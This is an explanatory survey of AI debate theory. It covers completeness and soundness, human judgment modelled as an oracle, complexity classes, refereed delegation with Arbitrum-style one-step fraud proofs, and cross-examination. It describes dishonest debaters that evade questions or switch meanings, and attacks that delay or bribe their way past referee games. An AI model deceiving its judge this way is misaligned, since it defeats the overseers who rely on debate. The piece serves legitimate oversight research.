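# AI debate guarantees that depend on a judge checking one step

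## What the theorems assume about debaters, judges and human judgment

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on work that people cannot check in full. Two systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a weaker judge, usually a person, reads the argument and picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a training method in *AI safety via debate*. A system is rewarded for winning debates, and they hoped that the way to win would be to defend true answers. Theorists have since proved results about versions of debate. In most of these results, the debater with the right answer can win because the rules narrow the dispute to one small claim that the judge can check with little effort.

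Much of the training of language models relies on people rating their outputs, and the ratings are only as good as the raters' ability to tell good work from bad. Irving and colleagues distinguish tasks that a person can demonstrate from tasks that a person cannot do but can still judge, such as a robot's backflip. In a third kind of task, such as legal drafting, the answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to find. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that misplaced commas in laws and contracts have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so every passage has to be right. But developers cannot pay lawyers to read a whole contract for each training label. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, give the example of a model that reads hundreds of pages of a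 company's records and answers, for each law, whether the company broke it. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, and Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, expect it to be most severe once AI systems match or exceed people across many tasks.

### The debate game

In the basic game, both debaters see the question and each states an answer. They then take turns making brief statements, up to a fixed limit, and the judge reads the exchange and names a winner. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is exactly the other's loss and neither benefits from going easy on the other.

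Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a choice of holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side resigns because it sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind. It does not end when the judge feels sure, since a judge who had forgotten about passports might have felt sure of Bali from the start.

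The full argument for preferring one destination over another is a huge tree of points, replies and replies to replies, and a debate follows a single path through it. That path is evidence about the whole tree only because each debater chose the strongest move available at every turn. Similarly, a novice who could never evaluate a professional's move in the board game Go can still count the score once two professionals have finished playing.

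Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They treat the claim as an empirical matter for free-form argument in front of a human judge. The theorems instead assume rules strict enough that some version of the claim can be proved.

### One false step: completeness and soundness

Suppose Alice, the treasurer of a club, reports that the club spent €18,400 last year, based on 1,024 receipts. The true figure is €18,300, because Alice entered a €50 receipt as €150. An auditor does not have time to read all the receipts. Bob, who has added them up, disputes the total.

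The auditor asks Alice for two subtotals, one for the first 512 receipts and one for the rest, and checks that they add up to €18,400. If they do, at least one of them must be false, and Bob identifies a false one. Alice splits that half in two, Bob again picks a false part, and after ten splits a single receipt remains. Alice has to say that it reads €150, and the auditor looks at it to check.

A decomposition splits a claim into smaller claims that together settle it, and the small claim at the end, here the amount on one receipt, is the leaf claim. If Alice's total had been right, she could have given true subtotals at every step, and the last receipt would have matched her figure whichever half Bob attacked. That is her honest strategy, the way of playing that the rules prescribe for a debater whose answer is right. When Alice is wrong, Bob's honest strategy is to keep pointing at a half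 that is false. He must know which half that is, and the receipt must be available for the auditor to read. Irving and colleagues illustrate the second requirement by noting that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin is never revealed.

Single errors of this sort do invalidate long arguments. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an internal model and withdrew three of them the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which two others depended. A reader who checks a few lines at random will probably miss such an error, but an opponent who knows where it is can point it out.

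Brown-Cohen and colleagues turn the idea into a definition. Take a question with a yes-or-no answer, where debater A argues for yes, debater B argues for no, and the judge ends by accepting or rejecting A's case. The protocol must satisfy two conditions:

- **Completeness.** If the right answer is yes and A plays its honest strategy, the judge accepts with probability at least *c*, whatever B does.
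- **Soundness.** If the right answer is no and B plays its honest strategy, the judge accepts with probability at most *s*, whatever A does.

The number *c* must be above one half and *s* below it. Where nothing in the game is random, as with the receipts, *c* is 1 and *s* is 0, so the honest side always wins. Where chance plays a part, running the debate several times and taking the majority verdict widens the gap between the two numbers. "Whatever B does" is meant literally, since the definition lets the dishonest side use unlimited computing power. The definition also tracks how long the honest debaters run, how long the judge runs and how many questions the judge asks. "Doubly-efficient" debate adds a limit on the honest debaters' running time, which the 2018 version lacked.

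Each condition assumes an honest debater. If both debaters lie, or if the one with the right answer argues badly, the definition guarantees nothing. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, note that debate therefore assumes that the two systems have equal abilities, that they have proper incentives to oppose each other, and that one of them is truthful. Guan and colleagues challenge the last assumption. They argue that a judge with a truthful debater already has a powerful ally, whereas oversight matters most when nobody knows whether any of the models can be trusted.

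Training is usually expected to produce the honest debater, because a system trained to win a zero-sum game has a reason to be honest if honesty is a winning strategy. This is plausible, but it is an additional assumption. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) observe that a winning strategy can exist even if a learner can't find it, and that earlier theory mostly analysed the game between already trained debaters facing a known judge.

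### Human judgment as an oracle

A leaf claim about a receipt is easy to check, but no one can write down a formula for whether a contract clause is fair to the tenant. To prove theorems about such questions, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a device from the theory of computation called an oracle. An oracle is a black box to which a machine sends a question, called a query, and from which it receives a yes or a no in a single step. No one in the model can see the oracle's inner workings or use them to predict its answers.

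The task then becomes a computation that sometimes consults the oracle. In the contract case, the computation is a set of plain-language instructions ("for each clause, check whether it conflicts with an earlier one, then ask whether a tenant would read it as intended"), and the oracle answers whatever calls for human judgment. The oracle can also stand for other outside feedback, such as search results or a camera reading. The transcript is the step-by-step record of the whole computation, including the oracle's answers. The judge in the holiday example now has two parts, a simple procedure that follows the rules of the debate and reads parts of the transcript, and the human answers that the procedure can request.

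The debaters, like the judge, may query the oracle that represents human judgment. Brown-Cohen and colleagues interpret a debater's query as a model predicting, from what it learned in training, what a person would say, and they don't count it as human effort. A real person has to answer the judge's queries, so the human effort in a debate is measured by the number of those queries. That number can stay small even when the debaters' transcript contains thousands of predicted answers. After training, the debaters continue without human feedback, and users rely on A's output unless B points out a flaw.

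These guarantees rest on two assumptions. The first is that the debaters predict human answers well, at least on the questions that decide the dispute. The second is that human judgments define what is correct, which *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes is standard in formal analyses of this kind. If the oracle answers that the clause is fair, the theorem treats it as fair. The basic model doesn't account for a person who misreads the clause, so the effect of judge mistakes on the guarantees needs separate treatment.

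### How hard a question is

Theorists describe what a protocol can do by naming a complexity class, which is a set of questions grouped by the resources needed to answer them. Below, "polynomial" means growing no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, which theorists usually treat as feasible. "Exponential" means at least doubling with each symbol added to the question.

| Class | Questions it contains | Example |
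|---|---|---|
| P | Those a machine can answer in polynomial time | Adding up a column of receipts |
| NP | Those where a machine can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, though finding one may be hard | Whether a school timetable without clashes exists |
| PSPACE | Those a machine can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs | Whether the first player can force a win in Go with a limit on turns |
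| NEXP | Those where checking a proposed solution may take exponential time, and the solution itself may be exponentially long | Whether a vast puzzle, described by a short rule, has a solution |

Irving and colleagues use the complexity classes P, NP and PSPACE, each of which contains the one before it, to measure what a judge limited to polynomial time can supervise. A judge who works out the answers alone can supervise questions in P. If a model proposes solutions and the judge checks them, supervision reaches NP. With two debaters and a polynomial number of turns, it reaches PSPACE, where the reasons for an answer can be exponentially larger than anything the judge could read. They call this an analogy and do not expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. The analogy gives an upper limit on what debate could supervise. In principle, the judge's weakness need not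 be what limits the system.

### Why one prover is not enough

For purely mathematical questions, a weak judge does not need a second debater. In an interactive proof, a single powerful but untrusted system, the prover, tries to convince a judge who runs in polynomial time and can toss coins in private. The judge must accept true claims with probability above 2/3, and false ones with probability below 1/3 no matter how the prover cheats.

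*The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1992) describes a way to test a prover's claim that two networks of points and lines are different, meaning that no renaming of the points turns one into the other. The judge secretly picks one of the networks, scrambles the names of its points and asks the prover which it was. The prover can always tell if the networks differ but can only guess if they don't, and the chance of guessing right in all *n* rounds is 1 in 2ⁿ.

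Adi Shamir, building on work by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, proved that single-prover interactive proofs cover all of PSPACE, a theorem known as IP = PSPACE. The proof rewrites the question as arithmetic. "X and Y" becomes the product *xy*, "X or Y" becomes 1 − (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*), and a long logical statement becomes a polynomial, which the judge can evaluate at numbers other than 0 and 1. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so a judge who picks a point at random will almost certainly catch a prover who lies about one polynomial.

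If the statement includes a human judgment, the judge would have to evaluate that judgment at values such as *x* = 17, which don't correspond to any question a person could be asked. A person can say whether a clause is fair, but not what the verdict would be if one letter of the clause were the number 17. Rewriting a statement so that it can be evaluated at such values requires access to the inner workings of the computation, which an oracle doesn't provide.

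A proof method relativizes if it still works when every party, including the judge, can consult the same oracle. The method behind IP = PSPACE does not relativize, and Chang and colleagues showed that the theorem itself is false for almost all oracles. In their argument, the oracle answers yes or no on each of the 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits, and the question is whether the number of yes answers is odd. A machine can check every string while storing little more than its place and whether the count so far is odd or even, so the question is in PSPACE. The judge has time for only a polynomial number of queries, so for nearly all oracles there is some string that it asks about with probability at most 1/3. If the count is odd, flipping the oracle's answer on that string makes the claim "the count is odd" false, but lowers the prover's chance of getting it accepted by at most 1/3. Completeness requires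 that chance to be above 2/3 before the flip, which would leave it above 1/3 afterwards. Soundness forbids that, so the judge must fail on one oracle or the other.

*The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* (Fortnow, 1994) attributes the failure to the algebra. It shows that IP = PSPACE does hold for oracles with an algebraic extension, which are roughly those that can also answer the "*x* = 17" kind of question. But nobody knows how to extend a lawyer's judgment in this way.

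Two competing debaters get around this obstacle. In the same counting question, Alice claims that the number of yeses is odd. She then says whether the count is odd or even among the strings that begin with 0 and among those that begin with 1. Bob names a half where she is wrong, she splits that half by the next bit, and after *n* splits one string is left. The judge checks it with one query to the oracle. As in the treasurer's game, no step requires knowing how the oracle works. In general, debate reaches PSPACE whatever the oracle is. But as noted earlier, Bob has to know which claim is false, and working that out can take him exponential time here.

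Chen and colleagues give this as the reason theorists turned to debate, although the 2018 paper opens with the more practical worry that some tasks are too complicated for a person to judge directly. Like Guan and colleagues, they also cite a rule of thumb from researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute that an interactive proof result must relativize to matter for AI safety. The rule makes sense when people supply the verdicts, but it is less compelling when the judge is a program whose code everyone can read. Even with an oracle, a single prover can be enough if the computation tolerates some wrong answers.

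UK AISI funds work on these protocols. Its research agenda, *Computational Complexity Theory*, lists four, from the original debate game to versions published in 2025, and calls all of them insufficient in at least some way. They differ in how much the honest debater must compute, what it must know and how the judge reaches the leaf claim. All four need a trustworthy answer about that claim. What follows if a judge can check one step, and when can a person or a model check it?

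## Disputes over computer programs, settled by checking one instruction

A judge can check the last step of a dispute if that step is a single instruction of a computer program. Suppose a company rents two servers to run the same long program, and they report different results. The company's own computer is too weak to repeat the run, but it can find out which server is wrong. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum showed how to do this for any program that a server can feasibly run in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (2011), and built a prototype for Windows software. The model takes its name from the journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013). The weak computer is the referee, which corresponds to the judge in a debate. It gets the right result as long as at least one server is honest, whereas a majority vote would need most of them to be honest.

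### Finding the disputed instruction

A program runs as a sequence of states, each consisting of everything in the machine's memory and processor registers at one moment. Each instruction turns one state into the next. If two servers run the program from the same state and finish in different ones, some instruction must have taken them from the same state to different states. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, call this the point of divergence. At least one of the servers executed that instruction wrongly.

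A state can be gigabytes in size, so the servers send hashes of states instead. A hash function turns data of any size into a short string, often 32 bytes long. If the function is good, nobody can feasibly find two inputs that give the same string. A server that has sent the hash of a state is committed to that state, because it cannot later produce a different state with the same hash.

Suppose a program runs for 2³⁰ (1,073,741,824) steps, and the servers agree on the starting state but disagree on the final one. The referee asks both for the hash of the state after step 536,870,912. If the hashes match, the servers diverge somewhere in the second half of the run, and if they differ, somewhere in the first half. The referee then asks about the middle of that half. Each round halves the disputed stretch, and the servers still agree on the state at its start and disagree on the state at its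 end. After 30 rounds the stretch is one instruction long, and the servers have sent a total of about two kilobytes of hashes. A liar can mix true and false hashes, so the servers may diverge in several places. The search may not find the earliest of these, but any one is enough to decide the dispute.

The referee must now run one instruction on a machine whose memory it has never seen. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (Nehab and Teixeira, 2022) explains how. To hash a state, a server builds a Merkle tree. It hashes each word of memory, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash remains at the top. To prove that an address holds a certain word, the server sends the word and one neighbouring hash from each level, and the referee recomputes the path to the top. For a memory of 2³⁰ words, the proof needs 30 hashes. One server sends such a proof for every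 word that the disputed instruction reads or writes. The referee checks the words, carries out the instruction and computes the new top hash. This server wins if the new hash matches the one it claimed, and otherwise its opponent wins.

### Why an honest server wins

An honest server gives the true hash every time the referee asks. Both servers accept the state before the disputed instruction, so it is the true state. The honest server's claim about the next state is also true, so the other server's conflicting claim is false. When the referee runs the instruction, it gets the honest server's hash. A lying server could avoid detection only by inventing memory contents that match the accepted hash, which would require finding two inputs with the same hash.

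The guarantee thus holds against opponents with realistic computing power, whereas the definition of soundness for debate allows the dishonest side unlimited power. Canetti and colleagues also have a one-round protocol that doesn't rely on hashes, but it covers a narrower class of computations, roughly those that many processors can finish very quickly in parallel.

The honest server only has to run the program and answer questions about its own run. Because the referee just compares two hashes, the server does not have to find its opponent's mistake, whereas Bob had to know which subtotal was false in the treasurer's game. If the server saves the state at the start of the current stretch, all 30 answers together take less time than one more run, apart from the time for hashing. This is much less work than in the PSPACE theorem for debate, where the honest side may need exponential time.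 Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduce their own protocols with a simpler one that uses the same halving. Debater A states the middle state of a run, debater B picks the half to pursue, and the judge checks that the last two states are one step apart.

For ordinary programs, a single server could also prove its result cryptographically, without an opponent. But Arun and colleagues estimate that producing such a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program. When two servers agree, using them with a referee takes little more computation than running the program twice.

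### One-step proofs on Arbitrum

*Refereed Learning* (2025) notes that one of the protocols of Canetti and colleagues is now in commercial use, where it gives competing provers a reason to be truthful. Developers have also built the design into services that rely on a blockchain, a public record kept by many computers that all repeat every computation on it. This repetition makes the results trustworthy but very expensive, so a blockchain such as Ethereum is a natural weak referee. A rollup runs transactions elsewhere and posts only the claimed outcome to Ethereum. In an optimistic rollup, the claim stands unless somebody challenges it. The three largest optimistic rollups, Arbitrum, Base and Optimism, held over $30 billion in February 2025, according to *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (Berger, Felten and colleagues, 2025).

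Arbitrum's technical documentation, *BoLD*, describes the protocol that Arbitrum now uses. Validators run the rollup's software and post or challenge claims. In a dispute, they first narrow their disagreement to one block of transactions out of at most 2²⁶, then to one of up to 2¹⁹ large steps within the block, and finally to one of the 2²³ instructions within that step. Finding one instruction among as many as 2⁶⁸ therefore takes at most 68 halvings. Because they search in levels, validators need detailed hashes only for the part under dispute.

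A validator then submits a one-step proof, which contains what the referee needs to run the one instruction still in dispute. The referee is a program on Ethereum that can execute a single instruction of WebAssembly, a simple low-level language that Arbitrum compiles its software into. Base's *Fault proof* describes the same design, with a game that narrows the dispute to one instruction and a virtual machine that can prove that instruction.

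### Agreeing on the program

Even when a referee can check an instruction, the parties must agree on what they were supposed to run. On Arbitrum, the starting state and the transactions are recorded on Ethereum, so every validator can repeat the computation. Arbitrum states that the protocol is sound only if the validators' software and the small machine on Ethereum always give the same results, and that an honest party could lose if the Ethereum program had a critical bug. Arbitrum's *Overview of BoLD* also mentions a two-day grace period after a dispute, when people on a Security Council can intervene.

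Machine learning makes this agreement harder to reach. Computers round the results of decimal arithmetic, so the order of additions can change the last digit. In the usual 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. Different graphics chips add numbers in different orders. Two honest servers could therefore train the same model and end up with slightly different weights, and the referee could rule against one of them.

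Arun and colleagues wrote a library that makes all hardware perform operations in the same order. It slows large matrix multiplications by less than 30% and adds around 60% overhead to training or running a billion-parameter language model. With the library in place, their referee searches for the first training step where the servers differ, then for the first differing operation within that step. Checking that operation takes about a hundredth of the compute needed to run the model.

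Settling disputes this way does not protect anyone from a bad program. If an electricity company's billing software applies the wrong tariff, honest servers will all compute the same wrong bill, and there will be nothing to dispute.

### Someone has to object

If nobody challenges a claim on Arbitrum within 6.4 days, Ethereum confirms it without running a single instruction. *Looking for Attention* (2025) points out that the scheme assumes at least one honest validator is watching and ready to start a dispute. If every party in *Verde* lies, the referee exposes all but one of them and accepts the remaining party's false output.

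Arbitrum uses deposits to discourage lying. On its main network, a validator who posts claims must lock up 3,600 ether, Ethereum's currency, and loses the deposit if a claim proves false. Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *BoLD* that when deterrence works and nobody lies, there are no confiscated deposits to pay the honest validators for watching, so the money has to come from somewhere else. Large deposits also keep out people of modest means, although Arbitrum lets them pool their funds.

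### Time to answer

Deadlines prevent a liar from avoiding defeat by never replying, but they also let a liar win by blocking the honest party's replies. The major optimistic rollups allow about a week because, as Berger and colleagues explain, the Ethereum community expects to notice and repair any full-scale blockade within seven days. The earlier Arbitrum protocol gave each side a single time budget for all its moves, like a chess clock, so it could withstand a week of interference without allowing a week for every reply.

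A cheaper attack is to bribe whoever assembles each block of transactions to leave out the honest party's move. Berger and colleagues model this as a bidding game. The defender must get *N* moves into *T* blocks with a budget *D*, and the attacker, who sees each bid before responding, has a budget *A*. The attacker can force a win exactly when

*A* ≥ *D* × (*T* − *N* + 1) / *N*.

A defender with budget *D* and *N* moves to make can bid *D*/*N* for each move, and the attacker has to match that bid in all but *N* − 1 of the blocks before the deadline. If the defender has 60 moves to make and the deadline is 50,000 blocks away, about a week on Ethereum, the attacker needs over 800 times the defender's budget. A long deadline therefore helps the defender even against an attacker who can bribe the producer of every block.

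Delay attacks exploited a different weakness. In the earlier Arbitrum protocol, a party committed only to the final state and played one opponent at a time. Alvarez and colleagues describe an attacker who controls *N* identities. One posts a false result. The others back the true result, challenge the false one in turn, and lose on purpose as slowly as the clocks allow, which is possible because a party that has committed to the right final state can still give wrong answers about the states in between. The attack delays the outcome by roughly 2*N* challenge periods, and Arbitrum guarded against it by admitting only a small list of known validators. Making a game zero-sum does not stop a player from losing on purpose if the player gains something outside the game.

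Nehab and Teixeira's protocol prevents a party from losing on purpose. Each party commits at the start to the whole history of the run by building a Merkle tree over the hashes of every state in it. Every later answer must come with a proof that it fits this commitment, so a party that has committed to the true history cannot give false answers. Honest parties can also defend one another's claims without trusting one another. In a test with a program of about 10 billion instructions, one honest party defeated 300 dishonest ones in a knockout tournament.

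In a knockout tournament, the honest party saves effort by playing only one match per round, but the rounds take time. Alvarez and colleagues calculate that eight false claims could hold up a simple tournament for five weeks if a challenge period lasts one week. BoLD also makes parties commit to the whole history, but it runs all the disputes at once and finishes within two challenge periods, however many false claims there are. However, the honest side's spending grows in proportion to the attacker's. *Dave* (Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira, 2024) estimates that the honest side needs at least 13.4% of whatever the attacker is willing to lose, so a rich enough attacker could exhaust the honest side's funds and get a false result confirmed.

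Their own remedy is a tournament that removes a claim only when it has lost more times than interference can explain, rather than after a single loss. This allows rounds much shorter than a week, and they expect disputes to end within two to five challenge periods. Both teams are comparing their own design with a competitor's, since Alvarez and colleagues work at Offchain Labs, which develops Arbitrum, and Nehab and colleagues work at Cartesi. They agree that the underlying choice is between spending more money and waiting longer. *BATTLE for Bitcoin* (2025) tries to ease this trade-off by letting the honest side fund each round's deposits from its winnings in the previous round, so that it can take on about twice as many opponents each time.

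### Why an instruction is easy to judge

All these attacks work by preventing the honest party from reaching the referee or by exhausting its resources. None of them relies on deceiving the referee about what an instruction does. The result of an instruction is exact, so the referee only checks whether two hashes match and never has to decide whether an answer is close enough. To check an instruction, the referee needs only the accepted hash and a few words of memory, whatever the program is for and however long it has been running.

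Anyone else can recompute the one right answer from the same values, so outsiders can catch a faulty referee as well as a server that reports a false result. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, count the work of Canetti and colleagues among the forerunners of AI debate, but note that debate theory has so far treated human judgment as a black box. If a dispute comes down to whether a contract clause is fair to the tenant, a second person can offer another opinion, but nobody can rerun the first person's judgment to check whether it was correct.

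## Debate between debaters of unlimited power

In a dispute over a program, the honest server only has to repeat a run that a machine can feasibly carry out. For many questions, no feasible run exists. A program could work out whether the first player can force a win in Go with a limit on turns, but every known method takes impossibly long on large boards. Irving and colleagues avoided this obstacle by giving both debaters unlimited computing power and assuming that each plays perfectly. They limited only the judge, to polynomial time. Under those assumptions, debate decides exactly the questions in PSPACE.

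### A game on a formula

For the theorem, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm *H* that runs in polynomial time and answers true or false. A judge working alone on a question *q* computes *H*(*q*). If a model, Alice, may first offer one statement *x*, the answer is true when some *x* makes *H* return true. Logicians write this as ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*), where ∃ means "there exists". If an opponent may then reply with *y*, Alice needs an *x* that makes *H* return true for every *y*, written ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*), where ∀ means "for all".

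| Moves | What the debate decides | Class | Closest training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | *H*(*q*) | P | Imitating labelled examples |
| One | ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*) | NP | Reinforcement learning |
| Two | ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) | Σ₂P | Two-round games |
| Polynomially many | ∃*x*₁ ∀*y*₁ ∃*x*₂ ∀*y*₂ … *H* | PSPACE | Debate |

Even a two-move debate lets a judge who can only compare two holiday destinations find the best of thousands. Alice names a destination and Bob may name a better one, so Alice can win only by naming the best.

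With four moves, the debaters might argue about this statement:

∃*x*₁ ∀*y*₁ ∃*x*₂ ∀*y*₂: (*x*₁ or *y*₂) and (*y*₁ or *x*₂) and (not *y*₁ or not *x*₂)

Every variable is either true or false. Alice argues that the statement holds and chooses the *x* values, while Bob chooses the *y* values. They choose in the order the variables appear in the statement. After four moves, the judge substitutes the values into the three brackets. Alice wins if all three are true.

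The statement is true, and Alice's honest strategy is to set *x*₁ to true, wait for Bob's *y*₁, and set *x*₂ to the opposite. The first bracket is then true because of *x*₁, and the other two are true whenever *y*₁ and *x*₂ differ. Suppose Bob sets *y*₁ to true, Alice sets *x*₂ to false, and Bob sets *y*₂ to false. The judge computes (true or false) and (true or false) and (false or true), which is true. If Alice had set *x*₁ to false, Bob could have won on the last move by setting *y*₂ to false.

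The order of the moves matters. If Alice had to choose *x*₂ before seeing *y*₁, Bob would copy her value. The third bracket fails if both are true, and the second fails if both are false, so the reordered statement is false and copying is Bob's honest strategy.

The judge evaluates only one of the 16 ways to fill in the four variables, and doesn't need to understand either debater's strategy. With 100 variables, the judge would still evaluate only one of about 10³⁰ ways. That one result is enough to answer the question because one of the debaters always has a winning strategy. If no choice of Alice's wins against every reply, then Bob has a winning reply to each of her choices. As in the treasurer's game, completeness is 1 and soundness is 0.

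### Why the game reaches PSPACE and no further

A machine with a polynomial amount of memory may run for exponentially many steps, but each of its states is short enough to write down. It gets from state *S* to state *T* in 2ᵏ steps if there exists a middle state such that, for both halves of the run, the machine completes that half in 2ᵏ⁻¹ steps. Applying this rule *k* times produces *k* pairs of "there exists" and "for all" and leaves a claim about a single step, which the judge can check. Disputes over programs use the same halving search, but here it applies to runs too long for any real server.

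Conversely, a machine with polynomial memory can work out who wins any such game. It tries each line of play in turn, backtracking at the end of each, and stores only the current line. A debate of polynomial length therefore can't settle anything outside PSPACE.

The halving works only if every step has one right outcome, so Irving and colleagues point out that it fails for simulations that involve chance, such as a weather model that adds a little random noise at each step. Alice could choose noise that makes every step look plausible but leads to a final result that would almost never occur. The theorem holds again if the random numbers are fixed in advance as part of the question. But they doubt that any real system could learn to play the resulting game, especially if the simulated process is chaotic. They leave finding a natural protocol for this case as an open problem.

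### Older games with a referee

The mathematical result behind AI debate dates from 1981, when Ashok Chandra, Dexter Kozen and Larry Stockmeyer published it in their work on machines that alternate between "there exists" and "for all". Feigenbaum (1998), in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, presents it as a game in which two players of unlimited power argue for polynomially many rounds, and a referee limited to polynomial time decides who is right. Irving and colleagues later interpreted the players as AI systems and the referee as a person.

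Feigenbaum's survey also shows that the details of the game matter little. Christos Papadimitriou replaced one of the players with someone who only tosses coins, asked whether the other could win at least half the time, and again got PSPACE. Hiding information from the players matters more. Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian (1997) studied a referee who sends each player a private question. One round is enough for PSPACE, and polynomially many rounds reach EXP, the class of questions that a machine can answer in exponential time. In the 2018 debate game, by contrast, both sides see everything.

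### Cross-examination

Experiments with people led to a way of hiding information in AI debate. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes work at OpenAI in late 2019 in which human debaters argued about short physics puzzles before judges who did not know the answers. One puzzle was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Free-form debates fell short, even with clever and motivated judges who spent about an hour. The dishonest debater ignored awkward questions, pretended to misunderstand them, or changed the subject.

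Forcing the debaters to focus on one claim at a time exposed another problem. A dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" can mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but that need not make the water spill over. The displacement of the ice and air together does not increase. The dishonest debater switched to whichever meaning defended the half of the argument under attack. Explaining this to the judge took more than the 250 characters the rules allowed.

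The remedy, inspired by a conversation with Chelsea Voss, was cross-examination. A debater may question a copy of the opponent saved when the opponent made the claim. The copy has not seen what followed, so it cannot adjust its answer to the attack. If copies consistently answer "ice alone", the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilled water. If they answer "ice and air", the honest debater attacks the claim about displacement. If they disagree, the honest debater quotes the contradiction. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes none of the judge's attention until someone quotes an answer.

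An operator can easily copy an AI system by running the same model again on an earlier part of the transcript. For human debaters, Barnes and colleagues proposed substitutes. In one, which they had not yet tried, each debater has a teammate who leaves the room and later answers using only the earlier part of the debate.

### Why fresh copies extend debate to NEXP

In the game for PSPACE, a debater can write down a whole state of the machine in one message. When a state is longer than the entire debate, Alice can only describe it loosely. Exponentially many states may fit her description, and she can switch between them just as the physics debater switched between two icebergs. Cross-examination makes her stick to one, even though the state is too long to write out. According to Barnes and colleagues, this expands the class of problems that debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP.

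Suppose a short rule determines which pairs of points are linked in a network of 2¹⁰⁰ points. Alice claims that the points can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked points match. A full colouring would be far too long to write down, but Bob may ask one copy of Alice for the colour of any point and a second copy for the colour of any other. He wins if he can show the judge two linked points with the same colour.

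If a valid colouring exists, Alice picks one at the start and all her copies answer from it, so Bob never finds a clash. If none exists, the colours her copies would give most often for each point cannot form a valid colouring, so at least one linked pair must share the same most common colour. With three colours, the most common answer for a point comes up at least a third of the time. Two fresh copies, each asked about one point in that pair, will therefore clash with probability at least 1/9, and if Bob tries 50 times, his chance of failing is below 0.3%. The judge only has to apply the short rule to confirm that the points are linked and compare two colours.

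Without fresh copies, Alice could remember her answer to the first question and choose her second answer to fit it. Bob has to know which of an astronomical number of linked pairs of questions will get clashing answers, which means knowing how Alice's copies would answer.

László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund had shown in 1991 that a judge can decide any problem in NEXP by questioning two cooperating provers who cannot talk to each other. Their proof uses the same kind of algebra as IP = PSPACE and likewise fails when the computation consults an oracle. Cross-examination works with any oracle, so it can accommodate human judgment. But it needs the two debaters to oppose each other and play perfectly, whereas the two-prover method works even if both provers lie.

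Training systems to play this game may be difficult. A dishonest debater needs its answers to agree with those of its other copies while surprising an opponent that is also a copy of the same model. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, where teammates lose if they make different moves but have no secret way to agree on one. They suspect that the game has no equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side would want to change), in which case training might never settle on a strategy. They also worry about a debater that answers every question evasively. UK AISI still lists bringing counterarguments and cross-examination back into a more recent protocol among its open problems.

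### How few bits the judge must read

A debate with a polynomial number of moves can still be long to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out how much of it the judge can skip. They define the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no question as the smallest number of bits, from the question and the debate combined, that a judge must read in the worst case to always name the right winner. The debaters can write as much as they like. The judge uses no randomness, but can choose which bit to read next based on the bits already read.

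To bound this number, they describe the question as a circuit, a network of gates that each take in two bits and output one. An "and" gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. The bits of the question enter at the bottom, and the answer comes out at the top. The circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from bottom to top.

In one protocol, the debaters work down the circuit from the top. Suppose Alice claims that the answer is 1. At an "or" gate she points to an input that she says is 1, and at an "and" gate Bob points to an input that he says is 0. They continue until they reach a bit of the question, which the judge reads. This is the formula game again, with "or" in place of "there exists" and "and" in place of "for all". The judge reads one bit for each move plus the final bit, so the total is at most the circuit's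 depth plus one, or 1,025 bits for a circuit 1,024 gates deep.

Another protocol is far more efficient when the circuit is deep. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob names one gate he says is wrong. The judge reads that gate's number, Alice's value for it and the values of its two inputs. If an input is a bit of the question, the judge reads it from the question, so Alice cannot lie about it. Bob wins if Alice's value does not follow from the two inputs, or if he named the top gate and she wrote 0 there, which concedes the debate. Otherwise, Alice wins.

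If the true answer is 1, Alice writes the true values, so every gate's value follows from its inputs and Bob has no error to name. If the true answer is 0 and Alice writes 1 at the top, at least one gate's value doesn't follow from its inputs, and Bob names such a gate. One must exist because if every value followed from its inputs, the values just above the question would be correct, then those one level higher, and so on to the top, where Alice would have had to write 0.

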